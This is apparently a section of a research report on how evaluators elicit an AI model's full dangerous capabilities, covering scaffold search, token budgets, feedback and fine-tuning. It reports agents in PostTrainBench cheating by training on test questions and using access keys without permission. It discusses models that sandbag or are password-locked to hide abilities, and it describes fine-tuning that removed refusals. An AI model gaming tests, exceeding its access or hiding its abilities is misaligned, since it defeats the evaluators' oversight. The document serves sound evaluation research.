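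Meta-Harness, Lee and colleagues' automated search for scaffolds, produced one that averaged 48.6% accuracy on three text-classification tests, compared with 40.9% for the best scaffold designed by people. On 200 olympiad-level maths problems, a scaffold from the search that looked up similar solved problems added an average of 4.7 points across five models, four of which were not used in the search. On Terminal-Bench 2, Meta-Harness beat Terminus-KIRA by 1.7 points with Opus 4.6, but the search used the same tasks as the test.

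Wang and colleagues compared this kind of automated search with repeated attempts using the original scaffold. When the models had no answer checks to learn from, running the original scaffold five times and letting the model pick its best attempt raised the average score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 68.2% to 72.3%, while rewriting the scaffold over five rounds lowered it slightly, to 67.4%. An assessor should therefore compare an automated search with repeated attempts at the same cost before crediting the new scaffold with any improvement.

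Stronger models tend to be better at the job. Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, gave AI systems a simple working agent to improve and measured the result on tasks they could not see. The score is

g = (s₁ − s₀)/(1 − s₀),

where s₀ is the agent's success rate before the changes and s₁ its rate afterwards, so g is the share of the possible improvement that the AI system achieved. On OfficeQA, a set of questions about documents, g rose from 0.03 to 0.49 over five successive GPT models. For five Claude Opus models it lay between 0.37 and 0.59 and did not rise at every step. The best result, 0.63 for Claude Opus 5, took the agent from 34% to about 76%.

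The starting agents were deliberately untuned, so these gains are larger than an assessor with a good standard scaffold should expect. On Terminal-Bench the best g was only 0.29. The new agents usually scored lower on the hidden tasks than the best score the AI system had seen during its search, so an assessor who reported that best score would overstate the gain.

A more awkward problem is whose ability the final score measures. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked strong models to build scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini on questions about what people in a story know, believe and want. The best scaffold raised its average accuracy from 49% to 91%. Most of the improvement came from moving the reasoning into ordinary program code, sending each kind of question to its own procedure and enforcing the answer format. On one of the four tests, the models building the scaffolds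 found that fixed rules could determine the answers.

Much of GPT-5.4-mini's score on these questions came from code written by a stronger model, so the score did not show that GPT-5.4-mini had a hidden ability to answer them. The combined score can still be the right one for judging danger, because an attacker could use the same code. But if only a stronger model can write that code, the attacker also needs access to the stronger model, and withholding the weaker one may achieve little. The assessor should record which model wrote the scaffold and check how much the scaffold can do alone.

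AI systems can also fine-tune other models. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gave them ten hours on a single processor to improve a small raw model's score on a chosen test. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on a test of calling software functions, better than the official version, but the official versions remained ahead across the tests as a whole. In *TrainExplorer* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol working in Codex raised the average score of another small model, Qwen3-4B, from 4.5% to 36.5%, below the official version's 44.8%. But on function calling it raised the model's score to 93.5%, above the official version's 84.0%. Success on one narrow skill may be enough for assessors, because they want to know whether the model can do one dangerous thing and don't have to produce a good general assistant.

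Some of the AI systems in *PostTrainBench* cheated by training on the test questions, downloading the official model instead of training their own, or using access keys they had found but had no permission to use. Someone has to check for cheating, which can be harder to spot than an ordinary bug because the score looks like a success.

Automation therefore shifts part of the work from people to machines, mainly writing and testing many versions of the scaffold. People still have to choose tasks that represent the danger, keep the test set hidden, audit the winning scaffold and decide what its score means. Computing costs also rise. Trying 60 scaffolds once each on 20 development tasks takes 1,200 runs, more than the roughly 1,000 in METR's usual test of a model, and each run on a long task can use millions of tokens.

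Having the model under assessment build the scaffold often takes the least effort, and that model may also be the strongest one available. But it would then help set the upper bound on its own ability, and if it were holding back, it could deliberately write a poor scaffold. A different builder avoids this problem but may write a weaker scaffold, so an assessor with enough resources should try both.

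## Setting token budgets and the number of attempts

Even in a good scaffold, a model can fail because the test stopped it too early. The assessor has to set the token budget, decide whether the model may submit more than one answer, and choose how many times to run each task. Published results often omit these choices. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 sources describing how developers and researchers had run seven tests, and 42 of them gave no token limit. A reader of those results can't tell whether a model failed because it lacked the ability or because it ran out of tokens.

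### Ways to spend more computation

The simplest way to spend more tokens on a task is to let one attempt run longer. The model can then check its work, notice a mistake and try another approach. Budgets run out faster than their size suggests, because they usually count what the model reads as well as what it writes. The scaffold sends the record of earlier work back to the model at every step, so a hundred steps with a 100,000-token record use ten million tokens.

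A long attempt soon exceeds the model's context window. Scaffolds handle this with compaction, in which the model summarises its earlier work and the summary replaces the full record. McFadyen and colleagues set their scaffold to do this whenever the record passed 130,000 tokens, about 65% of the smallest context window among their models. Compaction lets an attempt continue almost indefinitely, but a summary can leave out details the model needs later.

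The assessor can also let the model submit an answer, keep working in the same attempt and submit again, with or without telling it whether the answer was right.

Finally, the assessor can run many attempts in parallel, each starting from scratch. If each has an independent 10% chance of success, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. But an average success rate of 10% can also mean that the model always solves one task in ten and never solves the rest, in which case extra attempts add nothing. Someone also has to pick out the right answer from the parallel attempts, which is easy if the task is to open a locked file and hard if it is to design an experiment.

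### Telling the model whether it was right

McFadyen and colleagues tested models with and without feedback. With feedback, the scaffold reported whether each submission was correct and ended the attempt at the first correct one. Without feedback, it only confirmed that it had saved the answer. Both conditions allowed up to 999 submissions, though a separate model ended an attempt when three or more submissions in a row amounted to the same answer.

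Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. Resubmitting answers raised scores there by 25.2 percentage points with feedback and 9.3 without it, so most of the gain depended on information that a person with a real unanswered question would not have. McFadyen and colleagues had removed the multiple-choice questions to stop models from guessing. With feedback, any model can get a four-option question right by its fourth try. Open-ended questions are harder to guess, but a model can still work through a short list of plausible answers.

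Even without feedback, the scoring was generous, because an attempt counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct, whether or not the model could identify the correct one. When McFadyen and colleagues credited only the first or the last submission, scores fell on most of the tests. They fell furthest on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations graded against doctors' criteria, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

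Feedback made less difference on other tests. It significantly improved eventual success on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repairs, but resubmitting raised scores only modestly more with feedback (16.0 points) than without it (12.7 points). Its effect on eventual success was not statistically significant on HealthBench, FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) or TerminalBench (long tasks on a command line).

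Whether feedback inflates a model's score depends on the threat the test represents. An attacker breaking into a network can see whether they got in, so a test that withheld this information would be unrealistically hard. But someone following a model's instructions for growing a pathogen may wait weeks to learn that a step was wrong, and may never learn which one. For that kind of task, the score without feedback is closer to what the person could achieve.

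Feedback can also reward a model for passing the check without doing the task. *SpecBench* (2026) measures this by giving coding agents visible tests, each covering one feature, and scoring the finished program on hidden tests that combine features. For a database, the visible tests check selecting, joining and grouping records separately, and the hidden queries can use all three at once. If an agent scores much higher on the visible tests than on the hidden ones, it has partly fitted its program to the visible tests.

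### Gains from larger budgets

AISI's June 2026 study, by McFadyen and colleagues, is the most thorough comparison of budgets so far. It covers 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026, though no test included all of them. The main experiment ran six models on five tests, with 12 tasks in FrontierMath, 86 in TerminalBench and 100 in each of the others. The study also uses results AISI had already collected from two cybersecurity tests, one with ten models and the other with five. Models made five attempts at each task in both the main experiment and the cybersecurity tests.

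The study's token limits were one to three orders of magnitude above the usual defaults. Where the usual limit is a range, the table compares the study's limit with the top of that range. Gains are averages over models and both feedback conditions. The last column divides each gain by the base-10 logarithm of the increase in tokens, to show how fast scores rose.

| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | Limit in the study | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
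|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that raising token budgets above typical levels would improve scores little on either software test. For TerminalBench this is misleading, because the comparison covers a budget increase of less than 50%. Scores were still rising, at a rate that would add about nine points for a tenfold increase in tokens if it continued. The figure of 7.3 million tokens is also an estimate of what a model uses in 3.3 hours, the longest time TerminalBench allows for any task, and half of its tasks allow 15 minutes or less. AISI's summary of the same research uses a lower starting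 point: going from one million to ten million tokens raised performance on the two software tests by about 25%.

The two largest gains, on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, are also the least certain, because their margins of error are almost as wide as the gains. FrontierMath had only 12 tasks, so solving one more task every time raises the score by more than eight points. Newer models may also have seen some of its public problems in training.

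McFadyen and colleagues considered a curve to have flattened if the last doubling of the budget added less than about 0.3 points, which is equivalent to one point per tenfold increase. By that standard, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at ten million tokens, and all ten were still improving on the shorter cybersecurity tasks at 50 million. On Humanity's Last Exam, no model levelled off within the usual 64,000 tokens. Without feedback, five of the six levelled off before five million, and only Opus 4.6 was still improving. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off earlier, while the later ones generally kept improving. Results on SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern.

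HealthBench is the best counter-example to the idea that more tokens reveal more ability. All six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, but the models hardly ever used the ten million available to them. Without feedback, every attempt ended because the model kept giving the same answer. The models also had no tools to look anything up. The result shows that they soon ran out of different answers, but it is little evidence of what they could do with a medical library and a reason to keep working.

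### One long attempt or ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues also held the total budget fixed and compared one long attempt with ten attempts that each had a tenth of the tokens. A task counted as solved if any of the ten succeeded.

| Test | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Total budget at which ten did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | About 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | About 219,000 |
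| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |

Splitting the budget across several attempts began to help at smaller total budgets on the two question-answering tests than on the three tests that require many steps. When a model has to make a long repair to a program, a tenth of the budget may not be enough for it to understand the code, and ten attempts that all end before it does reveal no more about its abilities than one.

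The reported HealthBench gain is probably too large. An AI judge graded the answers, and its scores differed widely from those of two stronger judges, though they were higher as often as lower. Only the best of ten scores has to pass a threshold, so each extra attempt adds another chance for a grading error to lift a score past it. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such errors cancel out, but this is true only when scores are averaged. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam is more trustworthy because the judge wrongly accepted only one of 2,186 incorrect answers in a sample.

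On all five tests, newer models benefited less from splitting the token budget across several attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 each did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. Assessors who save money by running many short attempts will therefore tend to understate the newest models' abilities most.

### Whether newer models need larger budgets

McFadyen and colleagues separated the improvement between model generations into three parts: how many tasks a model can solve in at least two attempts, how reliably it solves them, and how many tokens it needs. From the oldest to the newest models, the chance that a model could solve a task of average difficulty rose by about 63 percentage points on FrontierMath, 49 on the cybersecurity tasks and 25 on TerminalBench, but by less than 4 on SWE-Bench Pro. Reliability improved on every test except HealthBench.

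On four of the six tests in this analysis, the newest models also needed fewer tokens for the tasks they could solve. On the cybersecurity tasks, they used roughly a quarter as many as the oldest models. A fixed limit therefore restricts the newer model less on tasks that both generations can do. It hides more of the newer model's ability only because that model can also do harder tasks, which need more tokens.

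Which effect is larger depends on the test. McFadyen and colleagues measured how steeply each model's score rose with extra tokens after its first successes, and correlated this with the model's release date. The rank correlation, which is 1 when newer models' scores always rise faster, was 0.94 for cybersecurity, 0.60 for both FrontierMath and TerminalBench, and between −0.07 and 0.20 for Humanity's Last Exam, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench. AISI claims that a fixed budget increasingly understates newer models' abilities. These results support that claim well for cyberattacks and moderately for mathematics and command-line work, where each correlation is based on six models. The other three tests give it little support.

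AISI reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test. An assessor who gives a large budget to only the newest model could miss a dangerous task that an older model does better.

MIRI looked at a wider range of models and found diminishing returns in every half-year of releases. Scores at any given token budget rose over time, but the gain per extra token showed no consistent trend. This conflicts with AISI's results less than it first seems to, because on most of the tests, the number of tokens at which scores peaked also grew over time. The analysis also compared different models that had used different numbers of tokens, and many of its tests were sets of questions, so it could easily miss what happens when the same model works ten times longer on a cyberattack.

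### What a token limit does to measures of cyber ability

AISI first warned about budgets in March 2026. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security company Irregular each ran their own private hacking tasks with unusually high limits of 50 million tokens at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. The higher limits helped older models somewhat, but they helped models released since November 2025 more, and these newer models could make use of 10 to 50 times the usual budgets. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

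Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of points:

S(T) ≈ S(T₀) + c log₂(T/T₀),

where S(T) is the success rate with T tokens, T₀ is a starting budget and c is the gain per doubling. AISI gives the example of a model that might score 5% with two million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of 25 points over 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points each. At the same rate, the model would need roughly 650 million tokens to reach 50%. There is no obvious place to stop on such a curve, and every further step costs twice as much as the last.

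These tests had few runs per task, and AISI could not fully separate the model's effect from the scaffold's. It also warned that the pattern might not extend beyond cybersecurity.

AISI normally allows 2.5 million tokens per task when it measures time horizons. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says that this limit understates what models can do. The limit keeps results comparable across years, and without it the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate their time horizons in the usual way. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the 80% time horizon under this limit was doubling every 4.7 months.

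In June, AISI used a different statistical method to estimate horizons at several budgets. At the frontier, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the 80% horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. For one recent model, the horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours. The larger budget also made the trend for models released in the past year about 60% steeper. If horizons doubled every 4.7 months at the smaller budget, they would grow about sixfold in a year. With a trend 60% steeper, they would double every 2.9 months and grow about seventeenfold in a year, so the ratio between the two measurements would nearly triple.

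This is the strongest evidence that the elicitation gap grows at a fixed budget, but the exact figures are uncertain. The longest task in the suite takes a person 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon is an extrapolation, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. AISI reports that, with 2.5 million tokens, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt and GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt. These results are hard to reconcile with a two-hour frontier horizon at the same budget, unless the failures came from shorter tasks or the estimate depends mostly on other models.

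A simulated attack called The Last Ones gives clearer evidence. Folkerts and colleagues, working for AISI and Irregular, gave models a foothold in an undefended corporate network and asked them to steal data from a protected database. The attack takes 32 steps, including stealing passwords, moving between machines and figuring out how unfamiliar software works. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours. No model completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. With up to 100 million, a later version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

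A test that stopped at ten million tokens would have recorded no completed attacks for any of these models. Counting the steps each model finished would have shown some of the difference between them and helped to identify real inability. Sonnet 4.5, the oldest model that McFadyen and colleagues included from this test, stopped progressing within the budget, apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability. More tokens would probably not have changed the conclusion about it.

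### Why a fixed limit stops the longest tasks first

The tokens that an agent needs grow with the time the task takes a person. AISI took the cheapest successful run it could find for each of 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own hacking tasks, and fitted a power law,

T = a tᵇ,

where T is the number of tokens, t is the time a skilled person needs, and a and b are constants estimated from the data. The exponent b came out between roughly 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs about five to ten times as many tokens. Because AISI used the cheapest success for each task, the relationship cannot come only from models wasting tokens on long tasks.

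With a limit of C tokens, tasks longer than

t = (C/a)^(1/b)

are out of reach for a typical run, however able the model is. Suppose, for illustration, that an hour-long task needs two million tokens and that b is 1. A limit of 2.5 million then cuts off everything longer than 75 minutes. This makes no difference to a model that can only manage tasks of half an hour. A model able to do ten-hour tasks will seem to fail at anything over 75 minutes, and will need at least 20 million tokens to show what it can do. If the assessor keeps the limit fixed while models improve, the gap has to grow once their ability passes the cut-off.

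The law is too loose to predict the right budget for a particular task. Individual tasks vary widely around the trend, and AISI has tested it only in software and cybersecurity. The data exclude tasks that no agent solved within its budget, so the true exponent could be higher. AISI also offers a rule of thumb: thousands of tokens for a minute of human work, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These figures rise faster than the fitted exponents imply and are best treated as very approximate. Newer models may also need fewer tokens. Mythos Preview succeeded on tasks of eight hours or more with 2.5 million tokens, far fewer than the rule of thumb predicts.

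A larger token budget helps only if the smaller one was limiting the model. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), quadrupling the budget barely changed Opus 4.5's time horizon in Claude Code, so the budget was apparently not the limit there.

The longest software tasks do need very large budgets. MirrorCode, a test that Epoch AI developed with METR, asks a model to rebuild an existing program without seeing its code. The model can run the original, read its documentation and check its version against some of the tests. Epoch AI hides about a third of the tests on average to stop the model from storing the expected outputs. The scaffold is a simple ReAct agent with compaction, and the public leaderboard allows ten billion tokens and seven days for each attempt.

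With budgets of this kind, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology program of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed all but one of 2,001 tests. In another run, which had no time limit, a model worked on one of the largest programs for 19 days without human help.

Even with large budgets, Opus 4.7 solved only 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. None rebuilt any of the largest programs, although even failed attempts typically passed at least 90% of the tests. In some cases the budget may still have been too small. An April summary by Epoch AI, reproduced in Axis of Ordinary's *Links for 2026-04-12* (2026), reported that models were still making progress on harder programs when they ran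 out of tokens.

MirrorCode is favourable to AI in other ways too. The model can settle any question about what the new program should do by checking the original, which is possible in few real projects. The programs are also public, so models may have seen the code in training. Epoch AI found that models succeeded on several programs that showed no sign of memorisation and failed on some that did, but it could not rule out that memorisation helped. The results show that a model given a long run and a simple scaffold can do weeks' worth of work on a well-specified task. The benefit of a long run may be smaller for vaguer tasks.

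### What a standard test could have shown about Navier–Stokes

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). That is about 880,000 agent-hours, or roughly a hundred years for one agent running continuously.

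Suppose an assessor had tested the same model on this problem beforehand, with one agent, 88 hours and five attempts. Suppose also that each attempt had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The 10,000 agents would have had a 63% chance of finding the proof. The assessor would almost certainly have reported five failures, because the chance of even one success in five attempts would have been 0.05%.

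More attempts would not have solved the assessor's problem. To rule out a success rate of 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, an assessor needs about 30,000 failures in a row, three times the number of agents OpenAI had. If the agents shared partial results, single attempts would have been even less informative, because one agent working alone might have had no chance of success. The assessor would then have had to test the whole team in the scaffold that coordinated it.

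An assessor who can't afford a test on that scale has to extrapolate from smaller ones, which doesn't work if every attempt in them fails. Testing easier problems with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 agents would be more useful, because it would show how fast the success rate rises. So would giving credit for intermediate results, as AISI does for the steps of a cyberattack. Either method may fail for a problem that depends on one rare idea.

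How much the model contributed is also disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. If people supplied the method, a test without it would have measured something different from what the agents later did.

Feedback would not have overstated the agents' abilities in this case, because software can check a formal proof even when nobody knows the answer in advance, and a mathematician outside the test could use the same signal. Most users, however, lack the computing power. The five-attempt test might have fairly reflected what an ordinary subscriber could get from the model, while badly understating what its developer could do.

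## Fine-tuning the model to reach its full ability

Unlike a larger token budget, which gives the same model more chances to succeed, fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, so it can bring out abilities that none of the assessor's prompts would reveal. It also requires more from the assessor, who needs good examples or a reliable way to score the model's answers, computation, and permission to train the model.

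### Demonstrations and scores

In supervised fine-tuning, the assessor collects demonstrations, which are tasks with good solutions written out. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make it more likely to produce those solutions. For a hacking test, the demonstrations might be records of experts breaking into practice servers.

Reinforcement learning requires the assessor to recognise success, but not to have a written solution. The model attempts each task many times, a person or program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This only works if the model succeeds occasionally, because otherwise training has nothing to reinforce.

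Fine-tuning a model, whether on demonstrations or by reinforcement learning, takes more work than prompting it. Experts have to write the demonstrations, and reinforcement learning can take tens of thousands of attempts. Prompting is often enough to estimate what a subscriber could do with a hosted model, if subscribers can't fine-tune it. Fine-tuning is worth the effort when an attacker might have the model's weights, when the model refuses the task or handles a tool badly, or when the assessor suspects that the model has an ability it doesn't show.

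### Recovering an ability hidden behind a password

To test whether fine-tuning recovers hidden abilities, researchers need a model whose hidden ability they already know. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) made such models by training each one to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They then tried to restore the good answers without the password.

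The locked models had about 7 billion parameters. Their hidden skills were writing programs, solving mathematics problems, explaining mistakes in code, and answering multiple-choice questions from the MMLU test. On the tasks with long answers, one demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations worked little better than four. The multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a model learns much less from a single letter than from a full solution.

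Demonstrations in one subject usually unlocked the others too, even when each subject had its own password. Demonstrations in a subject the researchers had never locked did not help much.

The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers and used no demonstrations. In one version, the model wrote 640 solutions in each of 50 rounds, and the researchers trained it on the best 64 from each round. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining mistakes. It did worse on mathematics because the locked model was imitating a model that hardly ever solved a problem, so it produced few correct solutions to learn from.

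Some later results also show that very few examples can be enough. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), training on one correct demonstration fully restored the abilities of every locked model. But *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) found that fine-tuning could do much worse than a good prompt. It tested two versions of a Mistral model, each locked in two ways: with an ordinary password lock, and with circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal activity when the password is absent. The table gives the accuracy each method recovered.

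| Method | Password lock, base model | Password lock, instruction-tuned | Circuit breaking, base model | Circuit breaking, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Writing the start of the answer for the model | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added parameters | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
| Fine-tuning all parameters | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |

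No method was best on all four models. Fine-tuning was also inconsistent. On the password-locked base model, accuracy after full fine-tuning varied by about 17 points either way across five trials. An assessor should therefore repeat the training several times, also try prompts that take little effort, and keep the best result.

Prompts may not be enough for harder tasks. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues reported that only fine-tuning recovered a locked ability to write code. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) challenges this with a method that alters the model's internal activity as it runs, without retraining it. The method matched fine-tuning on eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. On coding tasks, however, it worked on models specialised for code but was fragile on a general reasoning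 model, whose writing it also made less fluent.

### Why a planted lock may open more easily

These experiments show that fine-tuning can remove a lock that researchers added, but a natural elicitation gap may have a different cause. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that a password-locked model can follow the simple rule of answering well if the password is there and badly otherwise. Training only has to break that rule. Their models had also been trained intensively on the hidden skill before they were locked, which may have made the skill easier to bring back.

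The locks seem to be shallow. Training a locked model on the weak model's poor answers, which it already imitated, slightly improved its accuracy on two of the four tasks. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) restored locked abilities by inserting the internal activity that a password produces. A wrong password of the same form worked as well as the right one, and part of a password restored part of the ability.

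To test whether more deeply learned locks were harder to remove, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to combine simple functions. Some models learned the lock from the start, and others learned it only after the task. Those locked from the start needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as the others. That was still few examples, but the experiment used only one artificial task and models with just 18 million parameters.

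The largest GPT-3's hidden ability in arithmetic did not depend on any such rule. The model had to write out its reasoning before answering, so demonstrations with only the final answers might have missed most of the ability. Redwood Research also points out that researchers can confirm that a method recovers an ability only up to a level they have already seen. They cannot build a test around an ability that nobody knows how to bring out.

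### Bringing out an ability or creating one

A rise in score after fine-tuning can mean that the model already had the ability or that the training taught it. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) say that training elicits an ability if the model could already produce the behaviour within a practical budget of attempts and computation, and creates one if it makes new behaviour possible within such a budget. The distinction does not depend on the training method, since demonstrations can contain something new and reinforcement learning can merely make a rare success common.

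They express this with a formula. Let p₀(y) be the probability that the model gives response y before training, and R(y) the reward for it. If training maximises reward while keeping the model close to its original behaviour, the ideal result is

q(y) ∝ p₀(y) exp(R(y)/β),

where q(y) is the probability after training and a larger β keeps the model closer to the original. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of a right answer by exp(10), or about 22,000. A model that was right once in 1,000 attempts becomes right about 96% of the time, while one that was right once in a million reaches only about 2%. If p₀(y) is zero, no reward can raise it.

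A large jump in score can therefore come from an ability the model already had. In this example, 1,000 attempts before training would have had a 63% chance of revealing it. Real training can reinforce a right answer only after the model has produced one. With a success rate of one in a million, the 32,000 solutions that Greenblatt and colleagues' model wrote would have had only about a 3% chance of including a right answer.

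| Behaviour before training | What it takes to make the behaviour reliable | Type of change |
|---|---|---|
| The model shows it in ordinary use | Good demonstrations or rewards | Elicitation |
| It appears once in many attempts | Finding the rare successes and rewarding them | Elicitation |
| It depends on a chain of steps that the model rarely completes | Search, tools or rewards for intermediate steps | Closer to creation |
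| The model never produces it | New information, such as further pretraining | Creation |

Li and Liu ran no experiments, and the boundary between eliciting an ability and teaching one depends on the budget. A behaviour that appears once in 10,000 attempts is within reach of a well-funded laboratory but not of someone limited to ten attempts. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a formal way to measure what a model learns from fine-tuning data, which could eventually make the boundary more precise. For now, the number of fine-tuning examples is a useful clue. One demonstration cannot teach a model to program, so if it restores that skill, the model must have had most of it already.

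When an assessor sets an upper bound on a model's abilities, the importance of distinguishing elicited abilities from created ones depends on who might use the model. Someone who steals the weights can do both, so the assessor has to count both kinds of ability. A subscriber who can only write prompts may never reach an ability that the assessor's training created. Counting that ability won't make the bound too low, but it may make it too high, which could lead the developer to restrict a harmless model.

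Abilities created by fine-tuning are more of a problem when the assessor wants to know what the model might do on its own. Redwood Research gives the example of training a model to behave harmfully whenever the date "2024" appears in its prompt. Even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, could probably learn this, so success would show little about what a model could work out for itself. Failure is easier to interpret, because a model that still can't do a task after training that might have taught it gives better evidence of inability than even many failed prompts would.

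### OpenAI's attempt at the maximum

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI made the larger of its gpt-oss models, gpt-oss-120b, as capable as it could in biology and cybersecurity before publishing the models' weights in August 2025. OpenAI aimed to match what an attacker could achieve with strong technical skills and millions of dollars' worth of computation, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

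The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model still did as well on general tests. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and to answer questions from specialist datasets. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking exercises and kept the professional-level ones for testing.

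OpenAI compared the results with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with its own o3. It had judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which a model would significantly increase existing routes to severe harm.

Fine-tuning substantially improved the biology scores, mostly because the model stopped refusing and used the browser. The fine-tuned model did slightly better than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and worse on the rest. On tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. In cybersecurity, the improvement on professional exercises was within the margin of error. Every model scored zero on attacks against simulated networks unless it received hints.

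The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's successful runs and a scaffold that chose the best of several proposed actions. None of these extra methods added more than four points in cybersecurity. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional set. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached High in either area, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

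Testing the fine-tuned model gives much better evidence than testing the released model, which scored zero on one biology test because it refused to answer, but it doesn't establish the model's maximum ability. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited, their scaffolds were simple, and further pretraining might have added knowledge. They also did not fine-tune o3 for the dangerous tasks, and their comparison with it relies on OpenAI's earlier assessment. If that assessment missed some of o3's ability, the finding that the fine-tuned model is weaker than o3 is less reassuring.

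The cybersecurity failures are also hard to interpret. The model often managed its time badly, made errors with its tools, or gave up and guessed. METR's guidelines treat some such failures as spurious. Reinforcement learning on hacking exercises did not fix the model's failures, which suggests they were harder to correct than they looked. However, Wallace and colleagues did not try scaffolds that divide the work among subagents.

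They also checked whether OpenAI had weakened the model in biology by roughly halving some of the biology-related data in its pretraining. The model did about as well as o4-mini, which had no such reduction, so restoring the missing data would probably not give attackers an easy gain. Stronger filtering may have more effect. In October 2026, AISI reported that data filtering worked in open-weight protein models but that fine-tuning might undo its effect.

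The small gain in cybersecurity fits METR's GPT-4 experiment, in which further elicitation added little after the developer's own training. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work as an agent. The biology results show that fine-tuning can still make a large difference when a model refuses or uses a tool poorly.

### When the model is better than its teachers

Fine-tuning can fail to bring out a model's full ability when nobody can demonstrate or recognise its best work. Demonstrations can then teach the model to perform below its ability, and reinforcement learning may teach it to exploit the graders' mistakes. If this argument is right, assessors need more effort as models improve, and eventually can't elicit a model's full ability at all.

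When Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often fell far short of their hidden ability. Even expert-quality examples fell short on the task of explaining mistakes in code, where the hidden skill came from reinforcement learning and was probably better than the examples. Greenblatt and colleagues noted that Anthropic had fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude in its safety tests, and that this weakened the tests' conclusions.

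Demonstrations also take more of an expert's time as tasks get longer. A hundred demonstrations of ten-minute tasks take about 17 hours, while a hundred demonstrations of eight-hour tasks take 800. Models may also surpass people at narrow tasks before they surpass them generally. Redwood Research suggests that a model might recognise the owner of an anonymous social media account from their writing style, which a tester in a hurry would never think to demonstrate.

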